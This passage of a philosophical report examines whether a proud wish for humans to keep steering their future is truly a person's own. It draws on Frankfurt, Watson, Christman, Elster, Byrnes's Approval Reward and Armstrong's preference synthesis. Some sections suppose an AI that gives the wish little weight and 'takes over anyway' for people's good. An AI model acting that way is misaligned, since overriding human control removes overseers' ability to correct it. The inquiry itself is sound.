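Tom and Edith both want the cure and the steering, but Tom is also torn about wanting the steering. Some days he is glad to be someone who insists on human control, and on other days he finds it childish. In 1971 Frankfurt said that such a conflict puts a person in danger of having no second-order volition, which would make him a bystander to whatever moves him. By Rostbøll's account, Frankfurt later went further and held that there is no truth about where an ambivalent person stands, because there is no position with which that person identifies. If so, an AI that tried to find out what Tom really wants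 would be looking for a fact that doesn't exist. Even if it described his conflict accurately, Tom would still have to make up his mind.

### Watson's objection

Edith wants to steer, and she also wants to want it. In "Free Agency", Watson asks why a second-order desire like this should have any special claim to be a person's own position. It is one more desire, so adding it only increases "the number of contenders". If Nora can be a wanton about her wish to steer, another person could be a wanton about her second-order desire to keep that wish, having it without caring whether it prevailed.

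Rory is proud and ashamed of being proud. On Frankfurt's view, the shame is Rory's own attitude and the pride is not. But suppose Rory is ashamed only because his grandmother taught him that pride is the worst of the sins. Watson observes that people can be as estranged from what they absorbed in childhood as from their appetites. A woman may shrink from divorce because of her upbringing, even though she sees no reason to stay married. Perhaps Rory's shame is like that, and his pride is more authentically his own.

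Asking whether Rory wants to be moved by his shame would not by itself settle the matter, because that want would be a third-order desire, and its authority would need explaining too. The same problem would arise for each higher desire unless something other than a still higher desire can end the regress.

### Frankfurt's replies

Frankfurt anticipated the regress. In 1971 he wrote that when a person identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so that no further question remains. Watson found this unhelpful because, if being decisive just means refusing to go any higher, the stopping point is arbitrary. And if the authority comes from the commitment itself, it doesn't come from the orders of desire, and a person might as well commit herself directly to a course of action.

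In "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987), Frankfurt admitted that his earlier account had been "terribly obscure" (Peeters 2016, *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*). His new account compares endorsing a desire to doing a sum. A person could go on checking her answer forever, but it isn't arbitrary for her to stop once she has no doubts left and expects every further check to agree. Similarly, she can stop evaluating a desire once she has no conflict or doubt about it. By deciding in its favor, she makes the desire fully her own, and to that extent she makes herself into the person she is.

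Comparing Edith's reflection to checking a sum explains why she may stop, but not why her endorsement carries authority. Someone who stops checking a sum believes she has found the right answer. Frankfurt denies that there is an independent right answer about what to care about, so Edith can be confident only that she would keep endorsing the wish however often she reconsidered it. That confidence doesn't give her endorsement authority, because a woman who is afraid of spiders can be just as confident that she will fear the next one.

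Decisions are also a poor sign of where a person stands. Tom might decide on Monday to be a firm believer in human control and be as torn as ever by Tuesday. The philosopher David Velleman raised a more worrying case, which Peeters discusses. Sigmund Freud had a patient who both loved and hated his father but acknowledged only the love. Velleman argues that the man fell ill because he had tried to disown part of himself, which is very like Frankfurt's cure for ambivalence. Frankfurt replied that repression hides a desire from the person who has it, while disowning a desire does not. This reply covers Rory, who knows that he is proud. It doesn't address Velleman's other suspicion, that people who disown a motive are often mistaking an ideal picture of themselves for the real thing, as Rory may be if he would like to think he is humble.

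By 1992, in "The Faintest Passion", Frankfurt no longer relied on decisions. He said that a person identifies with a desire when she endorses it and is *satisfied* with endorsing it. He defines satisfaction as "the absence of any tendency or inclination to alter" the state one is in, which has little to do with feeling pleased. Edith is satisfied if nothing in her pushes toward giving up her endorsement. Frankfurt calls such a person wholehearted, and Tom is the opposite.

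This ends the regress. Satisfaction is only a lack of resistance, so Edith doesn't need a third-order desire to endorse it. But Rostbøll objects that a satisfied person begins to look like the wanton, who also takes no interest in changing. He thinks we would need to know how she became satisfied, since a sedative could produce the same calm. Peeters adds that Frankfurt had always described persons as active in shaping their wills, and a mere absence of inclinations isn't something anyone does. Taylor, in *Identification and Quasi-Desires*, argues that the 1992 analysis fails because it still relies on people's attitudes toward their own desires.

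Nora, like Edith, has no inclination to change anything, so satisfaction can't distinguish them. The only difference is that Edith has a second-order desire, and Watson wanted to know why second-order desires have authority. Frankfurt's defenders can answer that Edith's endorsement represents her because nothing else in her conflicts with it. That seems right, and enough to show that the wish isn't foreign to her. But it makes ownership depend on inner agreement rather than on the endorsement's higher order. Frankfurt can therefore say confidently that Edith's wish is her own, though he has less to say about why Rory's shame should outrank his pride.

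### What a person cannot bring herself to do

Frankfurt also offered an explanation of what makes an attitude deeply a person's own that doesn't depend on ranking desires. *The importance of what we care about* (Frankfurt, 1982) describes what he calls volitional necessity, using the example of Martin Luther, who is supposed to have said that he could do no other. Luther had the strength and skill to recant, but he could not bring himself to will it. An unwilling addict can't help himself either, but he would be glad of a way out. A person under volitional necessity is unwilling to overcome the constraint, because it comes from what he cares about.

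In the 2004 lectures, Frankfurt says that a person may judge an action appropriate, or required, and then find that she can't go through with it. Edith could easily read the forecasts, conclude that humanity ought to accept the AI's offer, and then discover at the ballot box that she can't vote for it. Frankfurt would say that she had learned something about who she is.

The people in the running case chose to steer because they could not bear to come second. This could be volitional necessity, but it could equally be something closer to a phobia. A man who can't bring himself to enter an elevator is not usually expressing his deepest commitments, and he would welcome a cure. To tell the two apart, we have to ask whether the person would want to be cured. Edith would refuse and Rory would accept, so we still need endorsement to make the distinction.

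Volitional necessity also lets Frankfurt call some preferences crazy. David Hume remarked that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. Frankfurt agrees that this preference involves no error of logic, but he says we would consider anyone who had it a lunatic, because the rest of us could not possibly make that choice. A debunker probably could not say the same about accepting wars and disease for the sake of an attachment that began in pride, because plenty of people can imagine making that choice. Nations have fought costly wars of independence without first asking whether they would be better governed afterward.

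### Wanting and valuing

Watson thinks the authority Frankfurt was looking for comes from what a person values. He takes the idea from Plato, who held that judging something to be good is itself a source of motivation, separate from appetite. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racket, yet see nothing good about doing it. The pleasure it would give him doesn't count in its favor at all, so he has nothing to weigh against the injury.

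Watson describes two systems in a person. Her *valuational system* is the set of considerations that, together with her factual beliefs, lead her to judge what she should do. Her *motivational system* is whatever moves her to act. She acts freely to the extent that her values move her. These values include the principles and aims that, when calm and honest with herself, she would put forward as part of a good and defensible life. They have authority because they make up the point of view from which she judges everything else. She can reject some of them only on the basis of others, and if she rejected them all, she would have no point of view left.

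Watson also thinks that Frankfurt has the order wrong. People who face a choice mostly ask which action is worth taking, and they seldom begin by reviewing their desires. Once they judge an action worth taking, they want their desire to take it to prevail. Second-order volitions are then a by-product of values, which is why they so often seem to have authority.

On this account, Edith has to value human authorship, not just want to want it. The two scores are compatible with her valuing it, since she might judge that humans running their own affairs is worth the 0.3 difference. But the people in the running case have offered no reasons. If Edith would admit, in a cool moment, that humanity ought to take the offer, Watson would have to say that her wish, even if she is fond of it, resembles the squash player's urge.

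A person can still value acting on a wish that didn't start from a judgment of value. Watson's examples are food and sex. People value dining largely because they get hungry, and someone who had never been hungry could hardly understand the appeal. Many would be sorry to lose their appetite and live on tasteless capsules, even if the capsules nourished them perfectly. Edith might think of authorship the same way. Her wish for it came from pride, but she now believes that humanity would lose something worth having if it lost that wish. That belief expresses a value, so it would satisfy Watson.

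Watson concedes that the worry about *Brave New World* applies to his own theory too, since a state that can condition people's desires can also condition their values. He suggests that free people must be able to examine their values critically and change them, but admits that it is hard to say exactly what this ability is. People can also endorse doing something they don't think is best. A man may believe that practicing the cello would be the most worthwhile way to spend his evening, yet watch a football match instead without regret. Watson later accepted, in "Free Action and Free Will" (1987), that people can act freely in such cases. Frankfurt also points out that we all recognize many valuable things that we reasonably take no interest in, because they don't fit into our lives. So a list of what Edith judges valuable wouldn't settle what she should care about.

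Watson better explains why some attitudes carry authority when a person deliberates, while Frankfurt better describes someone who knowingly chooses the worse option and fully endorses her choice. They agree about Edith as long as she values human authorship. If she endorses her wish while judging that humanity ought to accept the offer, the wish is her own on Frankfurt's view but not on Watson's 1975 view.

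### Whose wish it is and what others owe

Even if Edith's wish is her own on either account, that doesn't settle whether others should honor it. Frankfurt was explaining what it is to have a will, act freely and be responsible for what one does, not what people owe one another. For example, the willing addict's craving is entirely his own, but pharmacists don't have to supply him with the drug.

In the 1971 essay, the main consequence of owning a desire is that the willing addict may be morally responsible for taking the drug. By the same reasoning, Edith may be responsible for the longer-lasting disease, while Rory has something of an excuse if his pride overpowers him at the ballot box. Owning a wish exposes a person to blame, but it is less clear that owning it entitles her to anything.

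Frankfurt says that a person who identifies with a desire gives it some place among her priorities. That gives Edith a reason to vote for human steering, but it doesn't give her neighbor one, because in Frankfurt's view things matter to a person only through what that person cares about. The neighbor would have to care about Edith first. Even that might not help Edith, since Frankfurt describes love as concern for the existence and good of what one loves. An AI that loved Edith in this sense could choose the 1.0 for her sake.

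To get from Frankfurt's theory to a conclusion about AI, then, someone has to add a premise about what an AI owes to people:

1. The wish that humans steer is truly Edith's own.
2. An aligned AI must honor any wish that is truly a person's own.
3. Therefore, an aligned AI must honor Edith's wish that humans steer.

Frankfurt's view can support at most premise 1. If honoring a wish only means giving it weight, premise 2 is modest, but the AI can set *w* at 0.05, take over anyway, and still satisfy it. If honoring a wish means leaving the choice to Edith, premise 2 is far too strong, because her wish is about how everyone is to live. Similarly, a man may wholeheartedly want his village to go to church on Sundays, but his neighbors are still free to stay home.

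Ownership could play a smaller part, as a way for an AI to decide which wishes to count. Suppose a hundred people all want humans to steer, and forty are like Edith, twenty like Rory, twenty-five like Nora and fifteen like Tom. A poll would count all hundred, but on Frankfurt's 1971 theory only forty own the wish. On his later view, sixty-five do, if the people like Nora are content to be moved by it. An AI that is supposed to act on people's values has good reason to care about the difference between a hundred and forty. But someone still has to decide how many are enough, and how much each wish should weigh against a war.

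An AI may also have to leave a decision to people who don't own the wish behind it. A surgeon must accept a patient's refusal of an operation even if the patient is as torn as Tom, because the decision belongs to the patient.

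## The objection that the endorsement comes from pride too

Edith wants humans to steer their future because she is proud. Pride may also be why she approves of this wish. If so, her approval gives the wish no independent support. Similarly, if two witnesses tell the police that a van was blue, but the second never saw it and is repeating what the first told him, the second report adds no evidence that it was blue.

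Watson argued that a desire about a desire has no special authority just because it is higher up. The objection in this section is about where the higher desire came from, so it would remain even if Frankfurt could answer Watson.

Whether people's approval of their wish also comes from pride can change who should steer. Recall the AI that was unsure whether human authorship was worth 0.5 or nothing. Learning about the pride returned it to even odds, and AI steering won by 1.0 to 0.95. Now people tell the AI that they approve of their wish. If pride would have produced that approval whether or not authorship is valuable, the AI should still take over. If the approval is as good a sign of value as the wish first seemed to be, humans should steer after all. The approval doesn't need to be strong evidence to matter, though. The two futures tie when authorship is 60 percent likely to be valuable,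 which requires people to be only one and a half times as likely to approve if it is valuable as if it is worthless.

The objection also affects people who never treated Edith's endorsement as evidence but thought, following Frankfurt, that it makes the wish her own. In *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, Hyun argues that appealing to higher-order desires can never guarantee that a choice is truly a person's own, because indoctrination or manipulation may have produced those desires too.

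### Where approval of one's own desires may come from

Steven Byrnes works on the safety of a possible future AI that would learn the way a human brain does. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), he hypothesizes that people's meta-preferences, meaning their desires about their own desires, come mostly from a brain signal he calls Approval Reward.

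Byrnes starts from the idea that the brain has a built-in reward function with dozens of items, which counts pain as bad, for example, and eating when hungry as good. People learn to want what brings reward. One of the items is Approval Reward. Suppose you and Zoe are talking and paying attention to each other. If she seems to feel good, you get a reward, and if she seems to feel bad, you get the opposite, so you come to want her to like you and what you are doing. The signal then spreads to similar situations, including those in which you only imagine what Zoe would think. Byrnes believes it probably fires thousands of times a day.

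Your reward function is inside your head, so it can respond to thoughts that Zoe can't read. Having a desire can therefore feel good or bad, depending on what Zoe would think of it. A man who would rather watch television than visit his mother may wince at the preference itself, even though nobody will ever hear about it. Byrnes concludes that what people call their true desires are roughly those that would impress their friends and idols. This is why someone can want candy without wanting to want it, or dislike homework and wish he liked it.

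Byrnes contrasts people with an agent that has goals but no Approval Reward. For such an agent, the main effect of wanting something is getting it. An AI that wants to cure cancer will also want to keep wanting this until it succeeds, because losing interest would make a cure less likely. Its meta-preferences just follow from its goals. If Edith worked like this, she would endorse her wish simply because she had it, and she would have endorsed a wish to be ruled by an AI just as readily.

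But Rory has the same proud wish as Edith and wants to be rid of it, so the wish alone can't explain why Edith endorses hers. On Byrnes's theory, the difference could be in whom they admire. Rory is still trying to please his grandmother, while Edith may have grown up on stories about people who fought for independence. The theory therefore makes the endorsement somewhat more independent of the wish, since it reflects what admired people would think. That may not help much in the running case, where everyone is proud and wants humans to steer. When they imagine what their friends would think of the wish, they mostly imagine the approval of other proud people.

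The objection also depends on which kind of pride this is. In his replies to readers, Byrnes traces the pursuit of prestige mainly to Approval Reward, and the pursuit of dominance mainly to a different social drive, which he says he hasn't thought about much. The people in the running case could not bear to come second. If they minded losing the admiration that goes with being first, their wish and their endorsement have the same source. If they minded losing dominance, the sources differ, even if Byrnes is right about everything.

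He may well be wrong. The cells in the hypothalamus that he thinks produce Approval Reward are hypothetical, and he says nobody knows all the details of how it works. His evidence about meta-preferences is mainly everyday examples, such as someone saving up for a car who enjoys telling friends about the plan. He allows that other things produce meta-preferences too. He also describes a loop in which Approval Reward changes what people want to be like, which changes whom they admire, and so what they find rewarding.

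One reader asked Byrnes how to understand what sociopaths want to want, since he thinks their Approval Reward is very weak. He answered that he didn't know, but in May 2026 he added that their case makes sense in his model after all. Another reader reported replacing the imagined judge in their head with a fictional character they chose, and then feeling proud of selfish acts for almost the first time. The theory predicts something like this, but it is one person's report.

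Byrnes's views are also still changing. In June 2026 he added a note to the top of *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, his earlier account of admiration, telling readers that they probably shouldn't bother with it. *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* starts from a different mechanism, a "norm system", which is a set of psychological mechanisms that people use to learn the rules around them, follow those rules and punish anyone who breaks them. If such a system exists, a person might approve of her own fairness because she has absorbed a rule, regardless of whom her fairness would impress.

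### Honesty has the same source

If Byrnes is right, people approve of many desires for the same kind of reason that Edith approves of hers, including desires that nobody wants to discredit. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes uses himself as an example. He thinks he is more scrupulous than average about honesty, and when a lie tempts him, he pictures someone catching him and feels ashamed. He feels this even when the other person would hardly mind the lie, and he is quite willing to annoy people by disagreeing with them in public. He decides that he really cares about his picture of himself as honest and correct, in which he takes pride, rather than about being caught.

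If coming from pride discredits Edith's approval of her wish to steer, it also discredits approval of honesty, fairness, and much else that holds a society together. Byrnes thinks that something like 99 percent of people want to follow and enforce norms for their own sake, that they do so because of Approval Reward, and that countries would otherwise have far more corrupt judges and tax officials. The objection to Edith proves too much if it also implies that an honest tax official's approval of honesty is worthless. Kahane found a similar problem with evolutionary explanations, which are hard to use against one value without undermining the others.

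Someone who presses the objection can reply that honesty doesn't depend on anyone's approval of it. Lies mislead people and waste their time, which would give Byrnes a reason to be honest even if he took no pride in it. This is a good reply, but it makes the objection much narrower. Anyone who gives it concedes that a desire can be sound even if pride produced both the desire and the approval. They can still claim only that such approval isn't *additional* evidence, so Edith needs another reason to favor human authorship, as Byrnes has for honesty.

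Hyun's worry about ownership needs narrowing too. Every endorsement has some cause, so having a cause can't by itself stop a desire from being a person's own. Hyun answers that authentic values have a history free of coercion, manipulation and constraint. But it is hard to say what counts as manipulation, and whether growing up proud is an example of it.

### Which histories make a desire a person's own

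The philosopher Robert Young suggested in 1980 that people are autonomous with respect to a desire if they still identify with it after learning how they came to have it. The people in the running case pass this test, since they learn about the pride and keep the wish. Christman, in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), thinks the test is too easy to pass, because conditioning might be strong enough to also control what people identify with. They would then still identify with the desire after learning its source. The objection about the two witnesses has the same structure, with pride in place of conditioning.

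Christman therefore asks how the person would have reacted to the process that gave her the desire. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his three conditions, which in simpler words are:

1. The person did not resist the development of the desire when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention.
2. Her lack of resistance did not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection.
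3. Her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

By minimal rationality Christman means, roughly, that her beliefs don't plainly contradict one another and her preferences don't go around in a circle.

If Edith could watch her wish for human authorship develop, she would see herself at seven, delighted to learn that humans are the cleverest animals. At thirty she would lose to her phone at chess and mind more than she expected. Later she would hear that an AI might run the world, and be indignant. It seems likely that Edith wouldn't have tried to stop this process, whereas Rory would have tried to stop his at every stage, so by Christman's first condition he isn't autonomous with respect to his wish. Nora has never thought about how her wish developed, but the condition also covers what she would have done if she had, and she probably wouldn't have resisted.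 Tom would have resisted on some days and not on others, so it is hard to say what the condition implies about him.

The second condition is the most likely to count against Edith, because pride often keeps people from examining themselves. A man too proud to consider that he might be proud fails it. But the people in the running case did examine themselves, and they accepted an unflattering answer. They also believe both scores, so they don't seem to be deceiving themselves about what they would give up. Christman uses "desire" broadly enough to include any favorable attitude, so we can ask the same questions about Edith's endorsement, and she seems to pass again.

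Christman wants a test of self-government, so the test has to use the person's own standards. This may seem to favor Edith, who is already proud when she watches her wish develop, since a humbler person would have resisted it more, but that person wouldn't be Edith. *Autonomous by default* (Quante 2012) examines a later version of Christman's theory, in which the person must not feel alienated from the desire when she reflects on how she came to have it. That version gives the same results for Edith and Rory.

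Mele points out that Christman's original conditions require rationality only in past reflection. A sprinter may have acquired her desire to run in the best possible way. But if she judges at the starting line that she shouldn't run, and can't control the desire, Mele thinks she may not be autonomous with respect to it. Christman told him privately that he wanted to require rationality in the present as well. The people in this report's recurring example could not bear to come second, which raises the same doubt about them. If some of them would vote to steer even after concluding that they shouldn't, they are like the sprinter who can't control her desire.

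In his later book *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Mele imagines two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works nearly all the time because she values philosophy above everything else. Beth is just as talented but more easygoing. Their dean wants Beth to publish more, so he hires brainwashers, who study Ann and then, overnight, give Beth the same values and erase any that would compete with them. Beth wakes up eager to work, reflects on her new values, and heartily approves of them. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous with respect to these values and Beth is not, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacity to control how her values develop.

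Ordinary pride seems closer to whatever made Ann industrious, which may have been vanity. It develops over decades alongside other values, and a person can use those values against it, as Rory does. But suppose someone had installed the pride in everyone overnight, together with a warm approval of it, and had removed whatever modesty was in the way. People would say exactly what they say in the running case, but they would be like Beth. So we can't tell from the endorsement alone whether the wish for human authorship is really theirs. We would also have to know how they came to have the pride and to approve of it, including whether a person or an AI persuaded them.

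### Sour grapes

In the fable that gives Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) its title, a fox decides that the grapes it can't reach are sour. Elster calls this adaptive preference formation, in which people unconsciously stop wanting what they believe they can't have, and he thinks it undermines their autonomy. He doesn't think character planning undermines autonomy. In character planning, people deliberately learn to like what is available, as a runner with a ruined knee might learn to like rowing. *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) examines Elster's argument.

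Unlike the fox, the people in the running case can reach the grapes. They say that the grapes are sweet, and leave them on the vine. Their *endorsement* might still be adaptive, since someone who has tried for years to be humble and failed may decide that humility is overrated. The wish for authorship could also disappear through adaptation after a handover, if people who can't get control back persuade themselves that they never wanted it. Their contentment would then be weak evidence that the handover was a good idea.

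Elster suggests at one point that adaptation differs from planning in that drives, rather than meta-preferences, shape what a person wants. If so, Edith's endorsement could not be the problem, since it is a meta-preference. Colburn rejects the suggestion, using an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman raised to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes, and wishes she had no such disobedient desires. That wish is a meta-preference, but it may itself be an adaptation to a society that offers independent women very little.

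Colburn proposes that autonomy suffers when an influence is *covert*, meaning that it could explain a person's preference only while she was unaware of it. For example, a cinema might flash single frames of ice cream during a film, leading the audience to buy some. Once a customer learns about the frames, they can no longer fully explain why he wants ice cream. He either finds another reason to have it or regards the craving as a nuisance. On this view, merely being unaware of an influence doesn't harm autonomy, since few people know why they like what they like.

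People know that pride influences their wish for human authorship and they still have the wish, so the influence isn't covert. But nobody has yet told them that pride may explain their endorsement too. Suppose someone tells Edith that she approves of her proud wish only because she is proud. If she stops approving, her approval depended on her not knowing this. If she laughs, says it's probably true and still approves, then pride wasn't covert at that level either, and Colburn would not object to it. Someone could ask what explains this reaction, but it isn't clear why any answer should make the wish less hers. If Edith's pride developed in the ordinary way, these theories give little reason to deny that the wish is her own. They leave open whether her approval is evidence of anything.

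### Support from something other than pride

In an example from *Autonomy, Value, and Conditioned Desire*, Jill wants to bark at anyone wearing a tie. She also wants to show respect to people in mourning, and if people where she lives do that by barking at ties, her wish to show respect supports her desire to bark. The paper calls a desire like hers authentic, meaning that we don't hesitate to call it our own, and contrasts it with alien desires, which seem to come from outside the self. Pride in honesty is supported in a similar way, because a person who lost the pride would still have reasons to tell the truth.

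We can ask the same about the endorsement of human authorship. If we set aside how much a person minds coming second, does anything else she values favor keeping the wish? She might think that people should take responsibility for their own affairs or learn from their own mistakes. But the scores of 1.0 and 0.7 already include whatever good the learning does for people's lives. Learning can count in favor of human steering only if she values it for its own sake, as a chess player may prefer a poor move she finds herself to a brilliant one that somebody whispers to her.

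Asking people for their reasons isn't enough, since almost anyone can invent a respectable one in a few seconds. It is more useful to change the case so that pride and the other value would lead to different answers. One change is to replace the AI with something that isn't cleverer than people, much as Freundt and colleagues replaced the other person with a coin toss. Another is to put humans in the cleverer position and ask what they think they owe somebody else.

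Greta teaches carpentry, and she lets her students ruin good wood because she thinks a table someone else has corrected isn't really theirs. She admits that she is proud and that her wish for humans to steer began with pride, but her endorsement of that wish has other support too. She would object just as much if an ancient book of rules, instead of the AI, offered to run the world and could somehow achieve 1.0, although nobody feels inferior to a book. If humans found a less intelligent species on another planet and could manage its affairs better than it does, Greta thinks they should offer advice and leave the decisions to that species, even at 0.7. She already had this attitude long before she heard of the AI, when she voted to let the tenants of a building she didn't live in run it themselves, and they ran it badly.

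Leo gives the same reason as Greta, in almost the same words. But he wouldn't mind the book of rules, which he calls a tool. He thinks humans should take charge of the less intelligent species, for its own good. At work he corrects his assistant's letters without telling her, and it has never occurred to him that she might learn from her own mistakes. Responsibility seems to matter to Leo only when someone cleverer would otherwise decide, so his endorsement fails the test. He may still be sincere, because people seldom notice that they have picked a reason to suit a conclusion.

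On Byrnes's theory, Greta's belief in responsibility might itself come largely from Approval Reward. She may have adopted it from a teacher she admired. Her position would still differ from Leo's, because the test requires only that the belief be independent of pride in coming first, not of everything the brain does with approval. The belief and that pride can both depend on Approval Reward and still have separate sources.

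Byrnes distinguishes two ways people come to take pride in something. Bob may become a proud wine connoisseur because the people he admires are connoisseurs (the "person-first" route) or because he loves drinking wine (the "desire-first" route). Byrnes is still unsure how the second route works. If it exists, some people may be proud of human self-government because they enjoy deciding things together, and would enjoy it even if nobody admired them for it. Like Greta, they would have independent support for their endorsement, though of a humbler kind.

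The people in the running case have given no reasons, so they could be like Greta or like Leo. If they are like Greta, an AI that treats endorsement as evidence has learned something new, and in the earlier example even a little evidence would be enough to make the two futures equal. If they are like Leo, the AI learns nothing from their approval that it hadn't already learned from the wish, but the approval doesn't count against the wish either. Leo really wants humans to steer, and according to the historical theories his wish may be as much his own as Greta's is hers.

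### Judging other people's true selves

Most people judge whether someone else's desire is authentic by impression rather than by tests like these. In *Value Judgments and the True Self*, Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found a bias in these impressions. People are more likely to see someone's "true self" in behavior that they themselves consider morally good.

The 130 participants in the first study read twelve short descriptions of a person who had changed. Four of the changes were for the better, four were for the worse, and four were neutral, such as a new preference in computers. Each moral change had two versions, so some participants read about a person who gave up drinking heavily and others read about one who started. Participants then said whether the change came from the person's true self, meaning the deepest and most essential part, from a "surface self" learned from society and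 other people, or from neither. They chose the true self more often when the change was good.

Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated the study with 803 Americans and found the same pattern. On average, participants traced 2.72 of the four good changes to the true self, compared with 2.14 of the four bad ones and 1.46 of the neutral ones. By a standard measure of effect size, the kind of change explained about 20 percent of the variation in these answers, down from 39 percent in the original study. In the story about alcoholism, 65 percent of participants saw the true self in a change for the better and 35 percent in a change for the worse. The story about a boss went against the pattern, with 44 percent seeing the true self in the good change and 59 percent in the bad one.

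The second study, which originally had 201 participants, tested whether judgments about a person's true self depend on the observer's morality. It described some people who had changed in a direction that conservatives tend to favor, such as from unpatriotic to patriotic, and others who had changed in a direction that liberals tend to favor, such as from denying global warming to supporting the environment. In Lee and Feldman's replication, participants rated on a nine-point scale how far the person's true self had emerged. Liberals gave the liberal changes an average of 6.11 and the conservative changes 4.89, while conservatives gave the liberal changes 5.57 and the conservative changes 6.63. The effect explained about 4 percent of the variation in the original study and 35 percent in the replication.

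Newman and colleagues also studied how people judge a man who is attracted to other men but believes that homosexuality is wrong. Liberals were more likely to attribute the attraction to his true self, and conservatives were more likely to attribute the belief. So observers tend to assign to the true self whichever attitude they agree with, rather than consistently choosing the higher-order one, as Frankfurt might, or the more spontaneous one.

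Someone who admires human independence will therefore probably feel that Edith's wish to steer expresses who she really is, and that Rory's shame comes from his grandmother rather than from him. Someone who dislikes pride will probably feel that the shame is the real Rory, and that Edith endorses her wish out of vanity. The suspicion that an endorsement is "only pride" may thus come largely from disapproval of what the person is endorsing. The experiments suggest that even strong impressions about which desires are authentic are weak evidence, though they leave open whether there is a fact about it.

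Some of the philosophers' examples are open to the same doubt. Most readers of Friedman's example want the wife to stop washing the dishes, and may find her reluctance more authentic for that reason. It is unclear how many readers would feel that Beth had lost herself if the brainwashers had cured her of cruelty instead of idleness. Watson's theory, which relies on what a person values, has the same problem. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) reports that judgments about what someone values also vary with the observer's moral views.

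If an AI used people's judgments to learn which desires are authentic, it would largely learn which desires those people approve of. It would do better to ask Greta and Leo about the book of rules, since it can record their answers without admiring either of them.

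## Armstrong's proposal to treat endorsement as a weight

An AI that gives the authorship wish some weight has to choose a number *w*, and in the earlier example the AI simply picked one. Stuart Armstrong proposed a way to calculate it from what is in a person's own mind. His procedure, preference synthesis, collects her preferences, gives each one a weight, and lets her meta-preferences raise or lower those weights before combining everything. Endorsing a wish increases its weight, but other preferences can still outweigh it. Armstrong can accept Watson's complaint that a desire about a desire is only one more contender, because his procedure only requires a weight for that desire.

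Armstrong set out the mathematics in *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* (2018). He thought earlier attempts had tried to be too elegant. Utilitarians who care only about pleasure have a tidy theory that ignores most of what people want, while the many papers on runaway trolleys examine a tiny part of the problem in great detail. Armstrong wanted a method that covers everything and is merely adequate, meaning that the result must not be disastrous by the person's current values, and that any value she holds strongly must strongly influence the result unless her other values strongly oppose it.

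In June 2019 Armstrong expanded the idea into a research agenda. He estimated at least a 10 percent chance that it would lead to a safe AI, and a 95 percent chance that some of its ideas would be very useful to other approaches. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) explains that the AI does most of the inferring, while humans supply the assumptions, the definitions and the method for combining the results.

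### Finding the preferences

Humans have to supply assumptions because behavior alone doesn't reveal what people want. A man who loses at chess may be a bad player trying to win or a brilliant one trying to lose, and he makes the same moves either way. Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve this problem.

Armstrong therefore looks for preferences in people's mental models. A *partial preference* is a comparison that someone makes in her head between two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich instead of poor, or walking home along the main road instead of down an alley. The authorship wish fits this form easily, since a person can picture the world with humans deciding, then with an AI deciding, and prefer the first.

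At any moment people have only a few such comparisons in mind, so the AI has to ask about the rest or predict the answers. But asking about a preference can create it. In Armstrong's example, someone who has never thought about liposuction will oppose it if the description begins with lazy people cheating, and favor it if the description begins with efficient people optimizing. Questions about authorship are just as easy to slant, since "Should we surrender our future to a machine?" and "Should children die so that we can feel in charge?" describe the same choice. Armstrong would use only short hypothetical questions that don't put people in an unusual state of mind.

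Armstrong would also give less weight to preferences about extreme situations, where people's ordinary concepts may break down. Living under a benevolent AI is probably one of these. If so, the wish for human authorship would lose some weight whether or not it comes from pride, while the wish not to die of a disease, which concerns something familiar, would keep its full weight. But plenty of people know what it is like to have someone else run their lives competently, so living under such an AI may not be so unfamiliar.

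### Weights and endorsements

In the 2018 version, every value has a weight from 0 to 100. A weight of zero can mean that the person has no opinion, or that she considered the matter and found it irrelevant. The weight reflects both how strongly she feels today and how strongly the AI estimates she would feel in futures where she has thought about the matter without the AI steering her. Armstrong suggests discounting later attitudes by a thousandth per day, so an attitude two years away counts about half as much as a present one. He admits that he hasn't worked out exactly which futures should count, and he considers that question vitally important.

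Each value also has an *endorsement* of every other value, from −1 for complete disapproval to 1 for complete approval. No value can endorse itself. When a reader asked why endorsement needs a separate number, Armstrong answered that a person may want to be thin, to be fat, or not to care about her weight. The third attitude is a negative endorsement of wanting to be thin, but it isn't a wish to be fat.

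Rory's attitude to human authorship is of this third kind. He wants to stop minding who runs the world, which is different from wanting an AI to run it. His shame should therefore be able to reduce the weight of his wish to zero but not below, and Armstrong's rule contains a floor for this reason. The rule puts a person's values in some order and goes through them one at a time:

*adjusted weight* = max(0, *own weight* + the sum, over all earlier values, of *adjusted weight* × *endorsement of this value*)

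A value can affect only the values that come after it, so the order matters. Sometimes no order is right, for instance when two values each disapprove of the other. Armstrong therefore applies the rule to every possible order and averages the results. The averaging only ensures that the method always produces an answer, and he tells readers who don't like mathematics that they can skip this part because "there is no real insight here".

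The 2019 agenda instead lets each meta-preference refer only to preferences below it, so the AI can start at the top and work down. Armstrong leaves unsolved the problem of preferences that refer to themselves or to each other in a circle. A higher preference doesn't always override a lower one. For example, he says a vague wish to live by some formal standard need not overrule a strong love for a particular person.

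### A worked example with invented numbers

Maya lives in the running case, and all her numbers are made up. They run from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 100, which makes no difference to the comparison, because dividing every weight by 100 also divides every result by 100. She has four values:

1. Humans should decide their own future (weight 0.6).
2. People's lives should go well (weight 0.8).
3. "I do not want to be moved by pride" (weight 0.5, endorsement of value 1: −0.8).
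4. "I keep this wish, pride and all" (weight 0.7, endorsement of value 1: +0.5).

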